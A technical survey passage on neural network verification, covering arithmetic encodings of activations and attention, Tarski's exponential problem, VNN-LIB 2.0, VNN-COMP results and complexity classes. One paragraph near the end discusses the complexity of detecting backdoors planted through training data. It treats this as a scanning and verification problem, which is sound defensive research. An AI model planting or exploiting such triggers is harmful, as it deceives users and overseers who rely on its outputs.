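1. a query Q · x, and for each position i a key K · wi and a value V · wi,
2. a score for each position, which is the inner product of the query and that position's key, often divided by the square root of the key's length,
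3. weights p1, …, pℓ, which a weight function computes from the scores,
4. the output, which is the sum of all pi · (V · wi).

Step 1 is linear. Step 2 requires products of variables because it multiplies entries of the query by entries of the key, and both depend on the input. Step 4 multiplies weights by values and usually requires products of variables too.

Theoretical work often uses "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position in a tie. The weights are then 0 or 1, so the output can be written as a choice among the ℓ values, without multiplication. The scores are still quadratic in general, so NRA can describe such a head exactly. LRA can describe some simpler heads, such as one Bollig constructs whose query is always the constant 1. Its scores are the entries of the sequence, and it returns the largest entry.

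All of this applies to sequences of one fixed length. A longer sequence needs more variables and therefore a different formula, and neither arithmetic, as used here, can express a property of sequences of all lengths. Bollig remarks that researchers have so far given little attention to verifying transformers.

### Activations built from the exponential

No NRA formula defines the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that some formula S(z, y) did. Since e^z = σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)), the formula

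there exists y such that S(z, y) and w · (1 − y) = y

would define w = e^z, which the previous section showed to be impossible. The same holds for the hyperbolic tangent, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, and for softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two scores z and 0, the first output of softmax is σ(z).

These functions have exact constraints if the language includes the exponential function as well as products. The table also contains NLReLU, a rarely used activation that applies a logarithm to the output of a ReLU.

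| Activation | Definition | Exact constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | y · (1 + e^z) = e^z |
| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) | y · (e^(2z) + 1) = e^(2z) − 1 |
| NLReLU | ln(ReLU(z) + 1) | (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and e^y = z + 1) |
| Softmax, output i | e^(zi)/(e^(z1) + … + e^(zk)) | yi · (e^(z1) + … + e^(zk)) = e^(zi) |

GELU, a common activation in transformers, is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. NRA cannot define GELU either. If it could, it could also define Φ by division, and then Φ's derivative, the bell curve, which is a constant multiple of e^(−z²/2). Dividing the curve's height at 0 by its height at z gives e^(z²/2), so NRA could then define the exponential of every positive number. GELU has no constraint like those in the table, because Φ has no closed formula in exponentials and logarithms. Some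 implementations replace Φ(z) with σ(1.702 · z), and the resulting function has the constraint y · (1 + e^(1.702z)) = z · e^(1.702z).

An exponential in the last layer can often be removed. Softmax preserves the order of the class scores, so a robustness query can compare the scores directly. Similarly, σ(z) > 1/2 is equivalent to z > 0. This simplification does not work for the attention heads of a standard transformer, because softmax computes the weights in step 3 and later layers use their exact values. An exact encoding of such a transformer needs linear constraints for its ReLUs, products for its attention scores and normalisation, and exponentials for its attention weights.

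### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

Adding the exponential function to NRA makes exact encodings possible. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every formula of this larger arithmetic, and the question is still open. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is one for verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations.

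One direction follows from the table above. If we replace every activation in a verification query with its exact constraint, an algorithm for Tarski's problem can decide the result. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already used this translation for sigmoid networks in *Verisig*, and concluded that verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This unproven conjecture in number theory concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, and Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that it implies a positive answer to Tarski's question.

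For the other direction, one has to express multiplication and exponentiation using only linear constraints and activations. The proof proceeds as follows:

1. **Inverse functions.** A query can require r = σ(a) where r is known and a is not. This makes a the inverse sigmoid of r, which is ln(r) − ln(1 − r). In the same way r = tanh(b) gives b = ½(ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)).
2. **Logarithm.** For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) = ln(r). For r between 0 and 1, NLReLU(r) = ln(1 + r), and a − 2b + NLReLU(r) = ln(r), because the terms ln(1 − r) and ln(1 + r) cancel.
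3. **Exponential.** The constraint y = e^x is the same as x = ln(y), so exchanging the two variables turns the logarithm into the exponential.
4. **Multiplication.** For positive numbers, c = a · b means ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). For negative numbers, one multiplies the absolute values and adjusts the sign, and if a or b is zero, c is zero.

For r = 0.5, step 2 gives a = 0, b ≈ 0.549 and NLReLU(0.5) ≈ 0.405. The sum is 0.405 − 1.099 ≈ −0.693, which is ln(0.5).

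These steps translate any formula without quantifiers, but a sentence in Tarski's problem may also contain "for all". Wilkie proved that every formula with exponentials is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists". Isac and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the equivalent formula, so they use the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) in place of e^x. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that an algorithm can convert formulas this way in polynomial arithmetic with this function, and that deciding all sentences of that arithmetic would be enough to solve Tarski's problem. The function can be expressed with the logarithm and multiplication from steps 2 and 4.

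### What the theorem covers

The networks in the theorem have rational weights. The queries are quantifier-free formulas that may combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", apply any of the four activations, and relate inputs to outputs. The inputs need not be bounded. One hidden layer is enough for the hard direction, because we can make every variable of the formula a network input, compute each activation with one neuron, and put the remaining linear constraints into the property.

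Bollig proves the equivalence for the case where formulas on both sides may also contain quantifiers. That proof is shorter because it can translate "for all" directly and does not need the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). The version by Isac and colleagues is closer to practice because it assumes only an algorithm for the quantifier-free queries that verifiers receive. Neither version shows that verification is undecidable or addresses running time.

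The hard direction depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues name a proof without it as future work. NLReLU is in fact powerful enough by itself to define multiplication. For a, b and p that are at least 0, the equation

NLReLU(a) + NLReLU(b) = NLReLU(p)

means (a + 1)(b + 1) = p + 1, so a · b = p − a − b. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, p is 11 and the product is 6. The theorem therefore leaves open how much of the difficulty is present in ordinary sigmoid networks.

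A good deal of it is, because sigmoids can multiply numbers from any bounded range. As tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, one can use tanh freely:

1. **Reciprocals.** For s between 1 and 3, choose x with tanh(x) = s − 2 and c with tanh(c) = 1/2. The addition formula for tanh gives tanh(x + c) = 2 − 3/s, so 1/s = (2 − tanh(x + c))/3.
2. **Squares.** For s between 1 and 2, the difference 1/s − 1/(s + 1) equals 1/(s² + s). Six times this number lies between 1 and 3, so step 1 gives its reciprocal, (s² + s)/6. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting s leaves s².
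3. **Products.** Shifting and scaling by constants extends the square to any bounded interval, and products follow from squares, as in the previous section.

The sigmoids are the only nonlinear constraints in these steps, so a verifier that could decide all linear properties of sigmoid networks exactly could also decide every NRA query whose variables have known bounds. A verifier that did the same for NLReLU networks could decide every NRA query, even without known bounds. Moving from linear to polynomial properties requires a more expressive arithmetic for ReLU networks, but exactly verifying linear properties of sigmoid networks already involves most of the difficulty of polynomial arithmetic.

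### A decidable case with one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues found a class of sigmoid networks that can be verified exactly whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds. The networks have one hidden layer, each input ranges over an interval, and the requirement concerns only the outputs. The inputs then appear only inside exponentials, and one can replace the exponentials themselves with new variables. For example, setting w1 = e^(−x1) and w2 = e^(−x2) gives

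σ(2 · x1 + 3 · x2) = 1/(1 + w1² · w2³),

which is a polynomial constraint after multiplying by the denominator. Fractional weights become whole numbers if one first rescales the inputs, and negative weights need a variable for the reciprocal of w.

The method fails with a second hidden layer because the first layer's outputs then appear both as fractions and inside exponentials. It also fails if the property mentions an input directly, since x1 is the negative logarithm of w1. The result therefore does not conflict with the theorem's one-layer construction, where the property relates inputs to outputs.

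The result as stated also requires that e^b be rational for every bias b, with a similar condition on the ends of the input intervals. No rational b except 0 satisfies this, so almost no trained network does. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can satisfy it. The assumption is also unnecessary if the biases and interval ends are rational. All the exponentials in the formula are then powers of t = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator, and quantifier elimination reduces the query to the signs of polynomials in t with integer coefficients. Since t is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing its value to enough digits determines its sign.

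### Sigmoid networks as differential equations

For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues remove the exponential in a different way. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation s′ = s(1 − s), whose right-hand side is a polynomial. To compute σ(z) for a given z, they introduce an artificial time t and follow σ(t · z) from t = 0 to t = 1. This function starts at 1/2, whatever z is, and changes at the rate

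ds/dt = z · s · (1 − s).

At t = 1, s equals σ(z). For z = 1, for instance, s rises from 0.5 to about 0.731. For tanh, s starts at 0 and changes at the rate z · (1 − s²).

A whole network becomes a hybrid system, a model that switches between several modes and has its own differential equations in each. Every hidden layer is one mode:

1. On entering the mode, the system computes the affine inputs z of all neurons in the layer from the previous layer's outputs and stores them.
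2. It resets every s to 1/2 and the clock to 0.
3. All the neurons follow their differential equations until the clock reaches 1.
4. The system moves to the next layer, and after the last hidden layer it computes the network's output with an affine map.

Encoding a network with L layers, counting the output layer, and N neurons per hidden layer as a hybrid system takes L + 1 modes and 2N variables, apart from the clock and the output. The system can reach exactly the network's outputs, so the encoding introduces no error. The encoding doesn't make the sigmoid semialgebraic, because a solution of a polynomial differential equation need not satisfy any polynomial equation. Reachability for nonlinear hybrid systems is undecidable in general, and the tool Flow*, which Ivanov and colleagues use, computes sets that contain all reachable values and usually some others.

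The method's main advantage is that a controller and the machine it controls can be joined and analysed together, because differential equations often describe a vehicle's motion too. Ivanov and colleagues demonstrate this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must roll back up the opposite slope before it can climb a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoids each. They divided the possible starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches its goal with a reward of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The attempt on the last interval failed, and a simulation from its end point gave a reward of only 88, so the property is false there.

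They also compared the method with a mixed-integer encoding that approximates each sigmoid by linear pieces. At similar accuracy, the mixed-integer encoding was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. The hybrid system's running time grew linearly, because Flow* repeats the same kind of computation in each mode.

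## Which input-output properties need products of variables

In a query about a ReLU network, only the property can require products of variables, and it does if the set of input-output pairs it describes has a curved boundary. Below, x1, …, xn are the network's inputs, y or y1, …, yk are its outputs, and c, δ, ε and L are known constants.

### Linear properties of a single input

| Property | Allowed inputs | Negated requirement |
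|---|---|---|
| Output between −3 and 1 on a box | li ≤ xi ≤ ui for every i | y < −3 or y > 1 |
| Robustness in the maximum norm | ci − ε ≤ xi ≤ ci + ε for every i | yj ≥ y1 for some j > 1 |
| Robustness in the Manhattan norm | ti ≥ xi − ci and ti ≥ ci − xi for every i, and t1 + … + tn ≤ ε | yj ≥ y1 for some j > 1 |
| Output within δ of a linear model | li ≤ xi ≤ ui for every i | y > m + δ or y < m − δ, where m = a1 · x1 + … + an · xn + b |

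Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) give an example of the first row in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. A network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs acts as a car's adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). Its output is an acceleration, which must lie between −3 and 1.

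In the two robustness rows, c is an image that the network puts in class 1, and class 1 must keep the highest score when the image changes slightly. The maximum norm allows every pixel to change by up to ε, while the Manhattan norm allows a total change of ε over all pixels. For the Manhattan norm, each auxiliary variable ti is at least as large as the absolute change in pixel i. A larger ti only makes the bound on the sum harder to meet, so the constraints allow exactly the inputs within Manhattan distance ε of c. An image of 784 pixels requires 1,569 of these constraints. Without auxiliary variables, it would require one inequality for each of the 2^784 ways to choose the signs of the changes.

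The constraint in the last row includes both inputs and outputs, but it is still linear because it doesn't multiply them together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of this kind in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and its output has to stay close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model of the same controller.

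### Linear properties that compare two inputs

Other properties compare a network's outputs on two different inputs. The query then encodes the network twice, once with variables x and y and once with x′ and y′. For equivalence, the second encoding is of a different network.

| Property | Link between the inputs | Negated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in x1 | x1 ≤ x1′, and xi = xi′ for i > 1 | y > y′ |
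| Equivalence up to δ | xi = xi′ for every i | y − y′ > δ or y′ − y > δ |
| Individual fairness | xi = xi′ for every non-sensitive i | for some i: yi ≥ yj for every j, and yj′ > yi′ for some j |
| Output changes by at most L times the largest input change | none | y − y′ > L · (xi − xi′) and y − y′ > L · (xi′ − xi) for every i |

The worked example N is not monotone in x1 on the box [−1, 1]². With x2 = 0, raising x1 from −1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. N satisfies the last row with L = 2, since changing both inputs by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

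Bollig illustrates fairness with a network that decides on loans. Two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, should get the same decision. The formula in the table describes a violation, where some class has the highest score for the first applicant but not for the second. It only compares pairs of scores, whereas Bollig's own formula lists every set of tied winners, of which there are about 2^k for k classes. The query remains linear if the non-sensitive features may also differ by up to ε.

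Permutation invariance means that reordering the inputs does not change the output. Bollig writes it with one copy of the network for every ordering, which would be 3,628,800 for ten inputs. If reordering also leaves the set of allowed inputs unchanged, it is enough to check that swapping two neighbouring inputs never changes the output, because repeated swaps can produce any ordering. For ten inputs, this takes nine queries with two copies of the network each.

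Verifying a property over two copies takes more computation, though, because the second copy squares the number of activation patterns. For N, the number rises from 16 to 16² = 256, and larger networks start from a far larger number. The need for a second copy is separate from the need for products.

A property can need alternating quantifiers without needing products of variables. Bollig's formula for surjectivity, which requires that for every output there exists an input that produces it, is in LRA. However, searching for a single witness cannot settle it, so it does not fit the queries that neural network verifiers accept.

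### Balls and ellipsoids

In the Euclidean norm, the allowed inputs around c form a ball:

(x1 − c1)² + … + (xn − cn)² ≤ ε².

An ellipsoid can have different radii in different directions. Its constraint is that the sum of pij · (xi − ci) · (xj − cj) over all i and j is at most 1, where the coefficients pij are known. The terms with different i and j tilt the ellipsoid, which helps describe correlated measurement errors.

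A box approximates a ball poorly in high dimensions. The smallest box containing the ball has half-width ε, but its corners are at distance ε · √n from c. The largest cube inside the ball has half-width ε/√n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the outer box's corners are about 55 times as far from c as the ball's surface is, and the inner cube is about 55 times narrower than the ball. As with Query B, a proof for the outer box may fail because of inputs outside the ball.

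The norm matters in the same way for a bound on how fast the output changes. With the Euclidean norm, the negated requirement is

(y − y′)² > L² · ((x1 − x1′)² + … + (xn − xn′)²).

For N the smallest valid L is √2, for the same reason that √2 is its maximum on the unit disc.

### Stability and braking distance

A controller is stable if it brings a system back to a target state. The standard way to prove this uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If its value decreases at every step, the system settles at the target. Quadratic functions are a common choice. Suppose that a system has the state (x1, x2), a network computes the control value u from it, and the next state is

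(0.9 · x1 + 0.2 · x2, 0.9 · x2 + 0.1 · u).

With V = x1² + x2², one step changes V by

−0.19 · x1² + 0.36 · x1 · x2 − 0.15 · x2² + 0.18 · x2 · u + 0.01 · u².

The negated requirement is that this sum is at least 0. The allowed inputs form a ring such as 0.01 ≤ V ≤ 2, which leaves out the target, where V cannot decrease further. At x1 = x2 = 1, V is 2. Without control (u = 0), V rises to 2.02, and with u = −2 · x2, V falls to 1.70.

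The term 0.18 · x2 · u multiplies an input by an output. In a ReLU network, u is an affine function of x1 and x2 on each activation pattern, so its product with x2 is quadratic, not linear.

A piecewise linear Lyapunov function avoids the products, and N can serve as one. With u = −2 · x2, the next state is (0.9 · x1 + 0.2 · x2, 0.7 · x2). Its N is at most 0.9 · |x1| + 0.2 · |x2| + 0.7 · |x2|, which is 0.9 times the previous value. If N is the Lyapunov function and a ReLU network computes u, the whole query is linear. But N does not work for every stable controller. With u = −x2, the state (0, 1) moves to (0.2, 0.8), so N stays at 1, while V falls from 1 to 0.68.

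Ladner and colleagues describe LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov stability benchmark that avoids products of variables. Its designers trained a small ReLU network to imitate a drone's motion and verified the controller against this network, so ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts. The result holds for the network, and extending it to the drone would also require a bound on the difference between the two.

Braking distance is quadratic too. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b). In metres and seconds with b = 3, that is about 67 metres from a speed of 20 and 267 metres from a speed of 40. Suppose that a cruise-control network sets the acceleration a for the next second, and an obstacle stands still at distance d. After that second the car has speed v + a and has travelled v + a/2. If it has not already stopped, it can still do so in time if

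(v + a)² ≤ 2b · (d − v − a/2).

With v = 20 and d = 80, full braking (a = −3) requires 67 metres and satisfies this condition, while accelerating at a = 1 requires 94 metres and violates it. Expanding the square gives v², a² and the product v · a of an input and an output.

When the obstacle is another car with relative speed r, and both cars brake at the same rate b, they do not collide if −r · (2v + r) ≤ 2b · d. The squares of the two speeds partly cancel, but the product r · v remains. Teuber and colleagues derive controller conditions of this kind from a safety proof for the whole system.

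### Power flow and overlapping boxes

Power grids show that the choice of coordinates can matter as much as the property. A grid consists of nodes, called buses, that lines connect. If the voltage at bus i has magnitude Mi and phase angle θi, the active power that the bus feeds into the grid is the sum over all buses k of

Mi · Mk · (Gik · cos(θi − θk) + Bik · sin(θi − θk)),

where Gik and Bik are known constants. A network that predicts the voltages and the power at each bus should satisfy this equation to within a tolerance δ. With magnitudes and angles as outputs, this property lies outside NRA because of the sine and cosine.

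If the network instead predicts the real part ri and the imaginary part si of each voltage, the same power is the sum of

Gik · (ri · rk + si · sk) + Bik · (si · rk − ri · sk),

which is a polynomial. The limits on the voltage then become harder, however. In the first coordinates, a limit such as 0.9 ≤ Mi ≤ 1.1 is linear. In the second it becomes 0.81 ≤ ri² + si² ≤ 1.21, which describes a ring.

Object detectors output boxes, and the usual measure of a good box is the overlap ratio. It divides the area that the predicted and the true box share by the area that they cover together. Let w and h be the width and height of the shared part, and A and A′ the areas of the two boxes. The ratio is at least 1/2 if

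w · h ≥ (A + A′ − w · h)/2, or equivalently 3 · w · h ≥ A + A′.

LRA can express w and h, which are differences of minimums and maximums, but not their product. A is also a product of variables, because the network predicts all four edges of its box.

A linear condition can guarantee a high enough ratio, but it also rejects some good boxes. For a true box of side 1, the ratio is at least 1/2 whenever each predicted edge is within 0.146 of the true one. A predicted box of the right size, shifted by 0.18 both horizontally and vertically, violates this condition although its ratio is still above 1/2. The object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe requires only that at least one predicted box still has the right object label with enough confidence, regardless of the ratio.

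### Borderline cases

Some conditions look nonlinear but have an equivalent linear form. In the table, z1, …, zk are the class scores before softmax, and p1, …, pk are the probabilities that softmax computes from them.

| Condition | Equivalent form | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| y1/y2 ≥ c, where y2 > 0 | y1 ≥ c · y2 | linear |
| y1/y2 ≥ x1, where y2 > 0 | y1 ≥ x1 · y2 | polynomial |
| y² ≤ 4 | −2 ≤ y ≤ 2 | linear |
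| x1 · y ≤ 0 | (x1 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x1 ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0) | linear |
| x1 · y ≤ 1 | the same | polynomial |
| pi > pj | zi > zj | linear |
| p1 > 0.9, two classes | z1 − z2 > ln 9 | linear, apart from the irrational constant |
| p1 > 0.9, three or more classes | e^(z2 − z1) + … + e^(zk − z1) < 1/9 | exponential |

The ratio in the first row stays linear even if the sign of y2 is unknown, because c is a constant. There are two cases, and the inequality reverses when y2 is negative. A relative error of at most 5 percent is linear for the same reason, even when the correct value is a variable.

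The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so a comparison between zero and a product of linear factors can be stated in linear arithmetic. One example is the requirement that a motor always push against the current direction of motion. Another is y1² ≤ y2², which is equivalent to (y1 − y2) · (y1 + y2) ≤ 0.

Comparing the product with 1 can require a formula that multiplies variables, whereas comparing it with 0 does not. For N, x1 · y equals x1 · (|x1| + |x2|). Where both inputs are positive, x1 · y ≤ 1 holds exactly on or below the curve x2 = 1/x1 − x1. Although N is piecewise linear, no linear formula defines this set, because its boundary is curved.

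With two classes, a softmax probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a threshold on it is linear. For example, the probability p1 of class 1 exceeds 0.9 exactly when its score leads by more than ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Because ln 9 is irrational, a verifier has to round it up to prove the property safely. With more classes, the threshold involves a sum of exponentials and has a curved boundary that no polynomial formula can describe, but two linear conditions enclose it. For ten classes, p1 exceeds 0.9 whenever class 1 leads each other class by at least 4.395, since each of the nine exponentials is then below 1/81. If any other class comes within 2.197 of class 1, p1 is below 0.9. The linear conditions don't settle cases where class 1's smallest lead is between these two values.

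### What the VNN-LIB format allows

VNN-LIB 1.0 borrowed its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, and Demarchi and colleagues describe each of its properties as a condition on the inputs followed by a condition on the outputs. Accounts of its arithmetic differ. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, whereas Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear constraints. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so in practice what was allowed depended on each verifier's parser.

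Benchmark designers worked around these limits by moving parts of the property into the network. For the taxiing aircraft, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a linear layer that combines them, so the property needed only bounds on the outputs. In the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf, the first part of the network predicts a solution with ReLUs, and the second uses squares, sines and cosines to compute how far the prediction violates the physical constraints. The property only limits the size of the violation. This moves the nonlinear terms from the property into the network encoding, but the verifier still has to handle them.

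Designers handled properties that compare two inputs by merging two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then cannot transfer bounds from one copy to the other.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. Its formal grammar allows products of variables, so a query can express balls, quadratic Lyapunov functions and braking distances as polynomials. A query can also declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, or as having the same structure with different weights, so monotonicity, equivalence and fairness no longer require a merged file.

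The grammar has no division, exponential, sine or cosine. Users therefore have to multiply out ratios by hand, and they still have to put a power-flow equation with angles into the network. A softmax threshold works only if the network file includes the softmax layer, and the property is then a simple bound on an output. Every variable in a query must also belong to a declared network. To express the Manhattan norm, users therefore have to declare either an extra network whose inputs serve as the auxiliary variables or a ReLU network like N that computes the norm.

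SMT-LIB distinguishes linear from polynomial queries with logics, which are named subsets of the language. For example, QF_LRA is quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, and QF_NRA is its polynomial counterpart. Daggitt reports that VNN-LIB 2.0 has a similar set of logics and a standard command for listing what a verifier supports. According to Roy and colleagues, this lets developers adopt the new format without supporting nonlinear arithmetic. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier, runs this command and publishes the results.

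### Nonlinear properties in VNN-COMP

The 2025 competition took place before the release of version 2.0. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 benchmarks. Benchmarks could still include nonlinear conditions by building them into the network, as ml4acopf does. At least three of the seven tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV) entered that benchmark. In 2026, nine of the 13 tools did.

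The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0. Of its 30 benchmarks, 26 also came in the old format, which tools could use if they did not support a construct in the new one. The other four existed only in the new format. Judging by their names, two of these test monotonicity and networks of identical structure on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The only one whose name indicates a nonlinear property is adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, which has 50 of the competition's 3,618 instances, or 1.4 percent. The organisers did not have a description of it when they wrote their report.

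The total scores show that at least two tools solved instances of this benchmark. It was one of six benchmarks in its track, and on each one the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportional share.

| Tool | Score out of 600 | Did it score on the nonlinear benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600 | yes, the highest score |
| Vibecheck | 574 | yes, at least 74 points |
| PyRAT | 478 | the total does not settle it |
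| NNV | 271.3 | the total does not settle it |
| n2v | 178 | the total does not settle it |
| CORA | 158 | no, its team did not list the benchmark among its entries |

These scores are a weak measure of how well the tools reason about products, because a counterexample earns as many points as a proof. A tool can search for a counterexample by running the network on many inputs and evaluating the formula each time, which is no harder when the formula contains products of variables. The choice of arithmetic matters only for proofs, which have to cover all inputs.

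Curved input sets can also cause problems when the organisers check a counterexample. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, while its output may miss them by up to 10⁻⁴. A tool can move each input variable back within its bounds if the set is a box, but rounding can push a point on the surface of a ball slightly outside, so searching a slightly smaller ball is safer.

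Query C, a search for a point in the unit disc with y² ≥ 2, shows the effect of the output tolerance. The input x1 = x2 = 0.7071 lies inside the disc and gives y² ≈ 1.99996, which is within 10⁻⁴ of the threshold. Under the competition's rules, a tool would receive full points for this input. But the input would not count as evidence against a tool that answered "unsatisfiable", even though that answer is wrong over the real numbers.

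## How worst-case complexity changes with the arithmetic

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the input. For a verification query, this length is the number of bits it takes to write down the network and the property. Linear queries mostly involve three classes:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Linear programming, which includes deciding whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution, is one of them.
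- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a Boolean formula, a satisfying assignment is such a certificate.
- co-NP contains the problems where every "no" has such a certificate.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers expect none exists. If finding a counterexample is NP-complete, then deciding whether the property holds is co-NP-complete, because the two questions have opposite answers.

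### ReLU networks with linear properties

The 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced the verifier Reluplex claimed that linear queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete. The claim is correct, but the proofs of NP membership and NP-hardness both had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without proving that a short one exists. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead:

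1. Guess for every ReLU whether it is active, which takes one bit each.
2. Replace each ReLU with input z and output y by linear constraints: z ≥ 0 and y = z if it is active, z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is not.
3. Solve the resulting linear program together with the property.

The query is satisfiable exactly when some guess leads to a solvable program. For Query A, one guess makes h1 and h3 active and the other two ReLUs inactive. The program then requires x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 > 2, which is impossible. The other 15 guesses also fail, so Query A is unsatisfiable. If the property contains an "or", the guess also includes which alternative holds. An extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers all piecewise linear activations by guessing a piece for each neuron. It also derives the missing bound from the fact that a solvable linear program always has a short solution.

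For hardness, one translates 3SAT into a query. This NP-complete problem asks whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, where the formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3" that must all be true. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the translation has to force each of them to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Sälzer and Lange do this with

|x − 1/2| = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x between 0 and 1 this is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only at 0 and 1. With two inputs, the sum of these gadgets is the worked example N with its inputs shifted by 1/2. For the clause above, the network also computes

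ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)).

With inputs of 0 and 1, this term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output is the sum of the n gadgets minus the sum of the clause terms, and the query is whether it can equal n/2. The gadgets sum to at most n/2 and the clause terms are never negative, so an output of n/2 means every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the single clause above, the input (1, 0, 1) gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, which is n/2. The input (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false and gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

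Katz and colleagues used the gadget ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), which for small ε is between 0 and ε everywhere on [0, 1]. At x = 2ε, for example, it is 0. It was supposed to be in that range only when x is close to 0 or 1. They fixed the gadget in a longer version of their paper, but Sälzer and Lange note that the gap in the membership proof remained.

The query in this reduction is about as simple as possible, with a box of inputs, one hidden layer, one output and one equation. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easier, because a network with at most 20 of them requires solving at most 2^20 (about a million) linear programs, however many inputs it has.

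### Alternating quantifiers

Stating some properties, such as surjectivity, requires both "for all" and "there exists". The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by their number of alternating quantifier blocks. NP and co-NP form its first level, and the second level includes questions of the form "is there a u such that for all v …?" and their negations. Researchers generally expect each level to be harder than the one below.

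Sontag proved in 1985 that, for every fixed k, deciding LRA sentences with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of this hierarchy. With linear arithmetic, real variables are therefore no harder than Boolean ones in this sense. Wurm points out that the argument with guessed activation patterns is the case k = 1. The network's inner values do not add a level, because the inputs determine them, so they can join the same block of quantifiers. A second copy of the network doesn't add a level either, so monotonicity and fairness are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, like simple bounds on the output. Surjectivity belongs to the second level.

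Wurm's main example of the second level is a backdoor, a flaw that an attacker plants through the training data so that the network assigns a chosen class to every input with a certain patch, the trigger. Finding a backdoor means deciding whether some patch works for all inputs. This problem is complete for the second level if each value in the patch comes from a finite list. Therefore, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no scanner can decide every case using polynomial-time computation and polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier. If the patch can have arbitrary real values, the problem is still in the second level by Sontag's theorem, but whether it is hard for that level is an open question.

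### Polynomial properties and ∃ℝ

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a quantifier-free polynomial formula has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains all problems that reduce to ETR in polynomial time. Every polynomial query about a ReLU network is in ∃ℝ because the network encoding and the property together form a quantifier-free polynomial formula.

The query is also ∃ℝ-hard, even for a network that returns its inputs unchanged. Any ETR formula can serve as the property, and a witness for the query is then a solution of the formula. Verification with arbitrary polynomial properties is therefore ∃ℝ-complete, with or without ReLUs in the network.

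A single polynomial equation in the property is enough for this result. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) states a lemma that turns every ETR formula into one equation of degree at most 4. The conversion gives every product its own variable w, with the equation w = a · b, and replaces t ≥ 0 with t = s² and t > 0 with t · s² = 1. Further variables reduce every equation to degree at most 2. The equations all hold exactly when the squared differences between their two sides sum to zero, and this sum has degree at most 4.

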